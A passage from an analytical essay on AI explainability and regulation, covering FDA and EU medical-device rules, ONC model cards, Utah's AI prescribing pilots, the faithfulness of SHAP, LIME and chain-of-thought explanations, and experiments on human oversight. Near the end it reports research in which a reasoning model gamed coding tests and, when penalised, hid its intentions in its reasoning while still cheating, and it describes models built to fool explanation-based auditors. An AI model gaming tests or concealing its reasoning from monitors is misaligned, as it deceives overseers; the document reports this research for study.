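US rules for medical AI rely more on testing than on explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic AI before a company can sell it, and generally asks for evidence that the device is safe and effective for its stated purpose. It does not require the company to explain individual outputs.

Testing can provide strong evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

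Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through a less demanding process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the companies reported only retrospective tests, which run the software on data that hospitals have already collected. These tests can measure how well software reads stored images, but not how doctors behave when they use it. Of the 130 summaries, 93 did not report a test at more than one site. Few devices on the market have evidence comparable to MASAI, which limits how far that trial can be used to defend unexplained AI.

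The FDA also lets a company plan for new versions of a model by submitting a description of the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a fresh review.

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, companies should consider who needs information, why, what it should contain, and where, when and how to provide it. Those who need it may include doctors, patients and hospital managers. The information should cover the device's intended use, performance, risks, limitations and place in the doctor's work. Companies should also describe the device's logic, but only where that information is available. The principles include an account of the model's reasoning as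 one useful item among many.

### Software that a clinician can check

In one part of US law, an explanation can take the place of FDA review. Congress decided in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device at all. It must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
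2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the guideline it followed and the patient's allergy and kidney results. The doctor can check each step, and Congress saw no need for the FDA to check them as well. Transpara could not qualify, however well its maker explained the scores, because it analyses images.

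In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for companies to add an inferior second option to avoid review.

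The fourth condition remains, and to meet it the FDA advises companies to describe in plain language the software's purpose, the data it uses, its underlying logic and its clinical validation results. Companies should also tell the doctor about missing information that could affect a recommendation. Software for emergencies generally fails this condition, because a doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no time to review the information.

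The exemption gives companies a reason to build software that doctors can follow, as Rudin would want. But it depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation, and a busy doctor may accept the antibiotic without doing so. It is unclear how much a description of a neural network's logic and training data would help her judge a particular recommendation. A company that offers such a description as the "basis" is asking her to trust its tests, which the FDA will not have checked.

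### The label on predictive tools

Many predictive tools reach hospitals inside their electronic health records. A rule published in January 2024 by ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme for this software, introduced transparency requirements for these tools. The rule reached almost all US hospitals, because certified software supported care at more than 96% of them, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

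From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these covered who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People in the field call this kind of disclosure a model card. A hospital considering a sepsis alert could compare the patients in the developer's tests with its own.

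The office then proposed to abolish the requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

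Officials published the final rule on 28 October 2026. According to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, they retreated on much of the proposal and removed only 14 criteria. The rule still removed the model card requirement and the developers' duty to apply risk management to predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office's reasons were that doctors rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the staff who buy, approve and monitor a hospital's software.

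The commenters have the stronger argument. A purchasing committee has weeks to read a list of 31 attributes, even if a doctor on a night shift predictably ignores it. The list also consisted largely of what advocates of testing ask for, namely evidence of validation and a plan for monitoring. Without the list, a hospital can get this information only by demanding it in the contract, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power or staff to do so. The FDA cannot fill the whole gap because many decision-support tools in health records fall outside its review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule still applies to those tools at the federal level.

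Supervision can uncover problems that no label would mention. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that officials sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers in the first three months. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinical staff then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. Many patients' treatment therefore depended on the human review, though the gap is not an error rate if the AI's job was only to clear the easy requests. Officials had not published the results of their checks, so the public learned them only through the lawsuit.

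### Device law in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies mainly on testing. A manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence for its device, state the device's purpose and limits in the instructions, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how badly a wrong result could harm the patient. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in these classes before sale.

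That outside assessment also makes a device's AI high-risk under the AI Act. An AI system that reads mammograms therefore has to satisfy both laws, while a simple wellness app in the lowest class usually does not become high-risk this way. To limit duplication, the notified body can check the Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, and the manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents.

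From August 2028, the Act's duties for providers and deployers will apply to manufacturers and hospitals in addition to device law. Manufacturers will also have to examine their training data for bias. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the group of products to which the Act's requirements do not apply directly, but the July 2026 amendment moved only machinery into that group.

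Neither law entitles a patient to the reasons for a diagnostic system's output, and the GDPR right seldom helps, because a radiologist normally reads the scan. The public also sees less of the evidence in the EU than in the US. The FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears, but EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class, which includes little diagnostic software.

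### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a way to introduce medical AI by gradually reducing supervision. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the system's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

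These stages are likely to reveal common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If a system makes a certain mistake with probability p, the chance that it never makes it in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it mistakes another skin condition for acne in 5% of patients. The chance that it gets through the first 100 patients without doing so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an attentive doctor will almost certainly notice. If it overlooks a dangerous allergy in one patient in 1,000, the chance that this never happens among the first 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the system would probably move to the last stage with the fault undiscovered.

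For acne creams that may be acceptable, because serious harm is unlikely and patients can stop the treatment. The same numbers would be much too small for blood thinners. In Utah's earlier pilot, where another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class is sensible, since a good record with one kind of medicine is little evidence of how the AI will do with another.

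The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, relaxes only specified rules for the company and is expressly not an endorsement of its system. The company must follow its safety protocol and meet reporting and evaluation requirements. The state publishes its agreements, including the benchmarks, so that outsiders can see the standard the company has to meet. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office has met with the board to work through them.

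The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. A patient who gets the wrong cream can therefore hold Nolla responsible, even if nobody can tell her why the system chose it. She would still have to prove that the output caused the harm.

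## Whether explanations are true to the model

Rudin and the advocates of testing both distrust post hoc explanations because an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. A letter that attributes an applicant's low score to her debts, when the model lowered it because of her address, would breach her GDPR right to an explanation, but someone would first have to show that the letter was wrong about the model.

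### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

A bank can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but it has no such check for an explanation of that prediction. The model's code contains every calculation, but when a model combines inputs, there is no single correct way to divide the result among them. SHAP uses a reasonable convention, which is to split a combined effect equally between the inputs.

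Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They can remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes more than when they remove others. But missing or replaced values in an application may themselves distort the prediction, so the change may be weak evidence of what drove the original decision. Researchers can also retrain the model without those inputs, but the result is a different model, and an outside auditor usually can't retrain a bank's model.

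Another approach is to build a model whose reasons are known, such as one that decides on race alone, and check whether the explanation method finds them. This gives a clear answer, but only for that model. Tests like these can expose a bad method, but they can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

### Models built to look innocent

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used models with known reasons to show how a dishonest company could deceive an auditor. LIME and SHAP work by running a model on altered copies of a person's record, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to tell copies from real records and built it into a two-part model:

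e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

In this example, the model f, which makes the decisions about real people, discriminates completely. The explanation method mostly measures a second model, ψ, which uses only a harmless input.

The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. f used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants. For the loan applicants, ψ used the size of the repayments relative to income. The last column shows how often the model built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as f.

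| Dataset | Records where LIME was misled | Records where SHAP was misled | Same decision as f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The company could deceive LIME and still make the same decisions as f every time. Deceiving SHAP was harder. The detector misclassified some real records as copies, so one loan applicant in five got a decision from the harmless rule. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so an auditor who uses both has a better chance of detecting the deception.

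An auditor could also ignore the explanations and compare approval rates for men and women. If a model decides on gender alone, a list of its real decisions would make it obvious that it approves one sex and refuses the other. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to produce misleading explanations, but they gave no evidence that any lender has tried it.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

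A bank acting in good faith can get different explanations of the same decision from two methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

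The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's card use first, missed payments second and income third, while SHAP ranks card use first, account age second and missed payments third. The lists share two of their three inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only card use has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the inputs that the other ranked low. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. But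 LIME and SHAP agreed closely about images when both treated large regions, rather than single pixels, as the inputs.

In a separate online study, the researchers showed data scientists and academics conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how to resolve such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

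LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A data scientist may know this, but an applicant who gets one letter won't know that another method would have produced a different main reason.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make explanations more consistent, but two methods can give the same misleading reason.

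### What applicants cannot learn from an attribution

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP can't generally show this for flexible models such as neural networks.

The difficulty arises because SHAP's shares always add up to the gap between a person's prediction and the average, a property that also makes the method attractive. Suppose a model uses only card utilisation, the applicant's prediction is 0.50 and the average is 0.70. Utilisation is the only input, so its share must be −0.20. Two models can both fit this description even if cutting her utilisation from 85% to 75% would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. SHAP gives −0.20 for both, so she can't tell from that number whether the cut would help.

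The theorem covers every method whose shares add up in this way and which, when inputs act separately, bases each share on that input alone. Let a be the probability that someone correctly concludes from the attribution that a change would help, and b the probability that she correctly concludes it would hurt, each measured on the model that is hardest to judge. Then

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

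This result covers the worst case, and real models might be easier, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval. They changed each input by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with the response expected from the attribution. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and similar methods that look only at nearby cases sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would work. On images, every method was close to guessing.

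Lenders that use complex models often choose tree-based ones, which these experiments did not include, so the error rates may differ for them. For an additive model, SHAP recovers what each curve contributes. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the proposed change. If an applicant asks how a ten-point cut in card use would affect the result, the bank can test that cut in the model.

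*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof of a further problem: when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose people with high incomes also tend to have high savings. A bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, while a stable ranking has to give the same order for both. A complete ranking can't resolve this by calling the two inputs equal, because it has to put one above the other. So a bank that retrains its model could give the same applicant a new main reason although nothing in her file has changed. It could avoid this by telling her that income and savings counted about equally, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

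### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for disputes, even if they are useful in engineering and research, because the people giving them have different interests in the two settings. An engineer debugging a model wants to know what is wrong with it, while a bank that has refused someone a loan has an interest in giving reasons that are hard to contest.

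The bank can influence the explanation without building a deceptive model like the one above, by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the group it compares the applicant with, or among models that predict about equally well. On the German credit data, the researchers used a common type of complex model and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant under a tree-based model also worked under logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for the same patient.

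Their most worrying example uses breast cancer data. The SHAP explanations for a model that was right 96% of the time were hard to tell apart from those for the same kind of model trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the explanations could not easily have told which model had learned anything.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors should test a model's decisions directly, and that lawmakers who don't want to give companies this much discretion should ban black boxes for the use in question. They wrote before the AI Act became law and before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A regulator could remove much of the discretion by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group, although the bank would still choose the model. The harder problem is that all 100 counterfactuals are true, so if one concerns the applicant's card debts and another her address, the bank can mention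 only the debts without saying anything false.

### How much an explanation rules out

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. "We refused you because your score was 0.50" describes the model correctly, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how the model behaves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, therefore define how much someone can conclude from an explanation:

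1. Take all the models the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows about them.
2. Keep those that would have given her the same result. Call this set P.
3. From P, keep those that would also have produced the same explanation. Call this set E.
4. Draw a random sample S of other possible applicants, and list the patterns of predictions that the models in each set could give them.

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, the models in E may be unable to produce some pattern that the models in P can. In symbols, with E|S and P|S for the two lists of patterns:

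Pr(E|S ⊊ P|S) > 0

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with 55% utilisation instead of 85%. If its model could be a decision tree of any size, the tree might approve that exact application and refuse her at 54%. It could also treat everyone else in the sample in any way and still produce the same letter. But if the tree is limited to K yes-or-no questions per person, it can sort people into at most 2^K groups. The applicant falls into one group and the counterfactual into another, which leaves fewer groups to separate everyone else. The letter therefore rules out some patterns of decisions for the rest of the sample.

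| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models whose curves are such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| A counterfactual found by ordinary search | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions that change only gradually, if the bank also reports the new score |
| The closest possible counterfactual | None of these | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

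The closest counterfactual is more informative because everyone nearer to the applicant than that point must get the same result as she did. In practice, search programs rarely guarantee finding the closest one. Collecting more SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals doesn't help, since a sufficiently complex model can match any finite number of them and still give any result for other inputs. The result for additive models slightly limits Rudin's case, because a model's form doesn't make its explanations informative if its curves can jump up and down without limit.

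This is a strict standard, because it counts only what an applicant can rule out with certainty. A model trained on real borrowers probably won't refuse people at 54% and approve them at 55%, so the letter may still be a fair guide, but the applicant can't see whether her bank's model makes such jumps. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are merely probable to future research, and their proofs cover only tabular data.

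### Three ways to respond

The bank can restrict the model so that lower card use never lowers the score. An applicant who would pass at 55% then knows that she would also pass at 40%, other things being equal. Koklev's tests of monotonic constraints like this one suggest that the loss of accuracy may be small.

The bank can also keep the complex model and report how stable the explanation is. It would check how far income, age and other inputs can change before its advice stops working, and tell the applicant. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards built around this information. If the advice holds only for a tiny range of cases, the bank shouldn't send the letter.

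The bank can instead use these explanations only for debugging, where Günther and colleagues accept that they remain useful. If SHAP suggests that a hospital's model relies on the brand of the scanner, an engineer can examine the data and run more tests, and a false lead wastes an afternoon of her time. Limiting the explanations to debugging avoids misleading loan applicants, who can't run such tests, but the bank still owes them an explanation and needs another way to produce it.

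### The reasons language models write

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, including one it did not make. If a bank gives a model an applicant's file and asks for a decision with reasons, the model generates the reasons as more text, and nothing ensures that the text describes how it reached the decision.

Many newer models, known as reasoning models, write out their steps before they answer. The model processes these steps as it continues, so they can affect the answer. That makes them better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a reason it writes afterwards, but they may still leave out something that mattered. To test for this, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written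 steps mention the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hints and reported lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

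These rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured faithfulness at 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on the method for judging whether the steps acknowledged the hint. It also describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A bank therefore can't assume that a faithfulness score from one of these tests applies to loan decisions.

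Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations on ordinary test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than other models but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

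The evidence closest to the loan example comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for characteristics that changed a model's loan decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. A standard language model and a reasoning model of the same size each had three such biases. The paper suggests that models can easily recognise and report an explicit hint but find it harder to state a bias learned in training. If so, the hint tests overstate how faithfully reasoning models would report the influence of an applicant's background.

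Whether a model mentions information that influenced it also depends on where the information came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models on 5,100 samples. All 15 were less likely to mention a preference from a tool's output than one in the user's message, and less likely to mention one they had to infer. Changing the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. A bank's model would get much of its information through tools and inference, for instance by retrieving a credit report and drawing conclusions from it.

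The bank also cannot assume that the model's reasons are faithful whenever its answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between accuracy and faithfulness, although the model tended to be less certain about its less faithful answers.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and often wrote down its plan to do so. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to hide its intentions but kept cheating. Its written reasoning therefore made the improvement look larger than it was. The researchers recommend against strong pressure on what models write while reasoning.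 The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning at all.

A bank can avoid much of this by keeping the decision and the letter separate. If a scorecard makes the decision and a language model only turns the points into plain sentences, an employee can compare the letter with the scorecard. If the language model makes the decision, the bank can test the decision instead of relying on the model's account of it. To do this, the bank changes one entry in the file at a time and runs the model several times on each version, since the answers may vary.

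### Tracing the computation inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers built a substitute for parts of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model from components that are easier to interpret, and traced which ones led to a given output. They then suppressed or activated the corresponding patterns in the original model to check whether the output changed as expected.

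One example was the sum 36 + 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The explanation was plausible and the answer correct, but the trace showed that the model had used a different method, which its own account could not have revealed.

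An auditor could in principle use the same approach to check whether a model represents an applicant's sex while processing her file, then suppress that pattern and see whether the decision changes. But the Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. A loan file can run to thousands of words. The substitute model also reproduces the original imperfectly, so Rudin's objection to second models applies here too. And a bank that rents a language model from a supplier usually has no access to its internal workings.

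Even a complete trace of a model's computation would not be an explanation in the legal sense. Anyone with the code of a tree-based credit model can follow every step from the application through hundreds of trees to the score, but the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a detailed account of every step is not concise or intelligible enough. Somebody would still have to select the few steps that mattered to the applicant and put them into plain language, and the applicant would have to trust that selection.

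## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Even an accurate explanation of a model's output may not help the person who receives it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help professionals decide better, overseers catch errors and discrimination, and affected people contest a decision or improve their position. In most of these experiments, nobody's health or loan depended on the decision.

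### Doctors who diagnose with AI

In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only an AI model's ratings. The others also saw heat maps of the X-rays, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

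Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The margins of error around these two gains overlap widely, so the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare different tasks. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

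Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments that compared AI advice with and without explanations to isolate the effect of the explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. On a task where people's accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point. The effect was 0.05 standard deviations in the most reliable studies, which is statistically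 indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in the least reliable. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly in their effect.

Specialists show a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and then to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it because the surgeons saw the explanations last.

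Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which might help more than a coloured map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first of these three saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

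However, GPT-4 itself got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a plain answer, so radiologists who simply copied it would have gained five percentage points in accuracy. When the researchers analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis left out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answer, though, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes still favoured the reasoning.

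GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject its wrong answers. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, and 80% with a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but here the list seems to have made a wrong first choice more convincing.

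### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by making the output look well founded, and average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
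| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 84 |

Her accuracy rises because she overrules fewer good recommendations, but she also accepts four more wrong ones. If only 60 of the model's recommendations were right, she would make 74 correct decisions without explanations and about 70 with them, assuming the same habits. An experiment with a good model can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they would reduce accuracy with a bad one.

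Jabbour and colleagues trained some of their models to be biased to test whether heat maps would help clinicians notice the faults. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The true effect of the heat maps could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

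The heat maps did not clearly worsen over-reliance, but they did not fix it either. To benefit from a heat map, a clinician has to realise that a highlighted patch of bone means the model's output was not based on the lungs, and then trust her own reading instead.

Clinicians also did worse after receiving wrong AI advice in nine of the ten medical studies that examined it, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. The evidence on explanations is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one experiment in which explanations helped clinicians both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports studies in which clinicians relied too much on AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

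Researchers often measure trust instead of decisions, which can be misleading because a good explanation ought to reduce trust when an AI's diagnosis is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, for example, cites a review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could reduce it.

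### Recruiters and bankers as overseers

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight does this. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

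One group of recruiters decided without recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME, so a recruiter could see plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female".

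The professionals followed the two models equally often, but even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still changed their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

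So professionals who knew that a model discriminated, and could see it on the screen, did not discount its advice. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the professionals would have discriminated more without explanations. They also had a financial reason to follow the advice, because most of them would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices.

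Employers create similar incentives. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. A recruiter can learn from an explanation that the model marks women down, but she also needs her employer's backing to act on it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy innovation team, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

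TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, rejects the assumptions that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. An explanation might help overseers know what to do and be able to do it, but it does little about their intentions.

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even after it was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. The researchers acknowledge that oversight sometimes works, and mention child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

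### Consumers who judge a credit decision

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of algorithmic credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. The team, four researchers then at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and two academics, asked each participant to imagine being the applicant in five decisions and to accept or challenge each one. They warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

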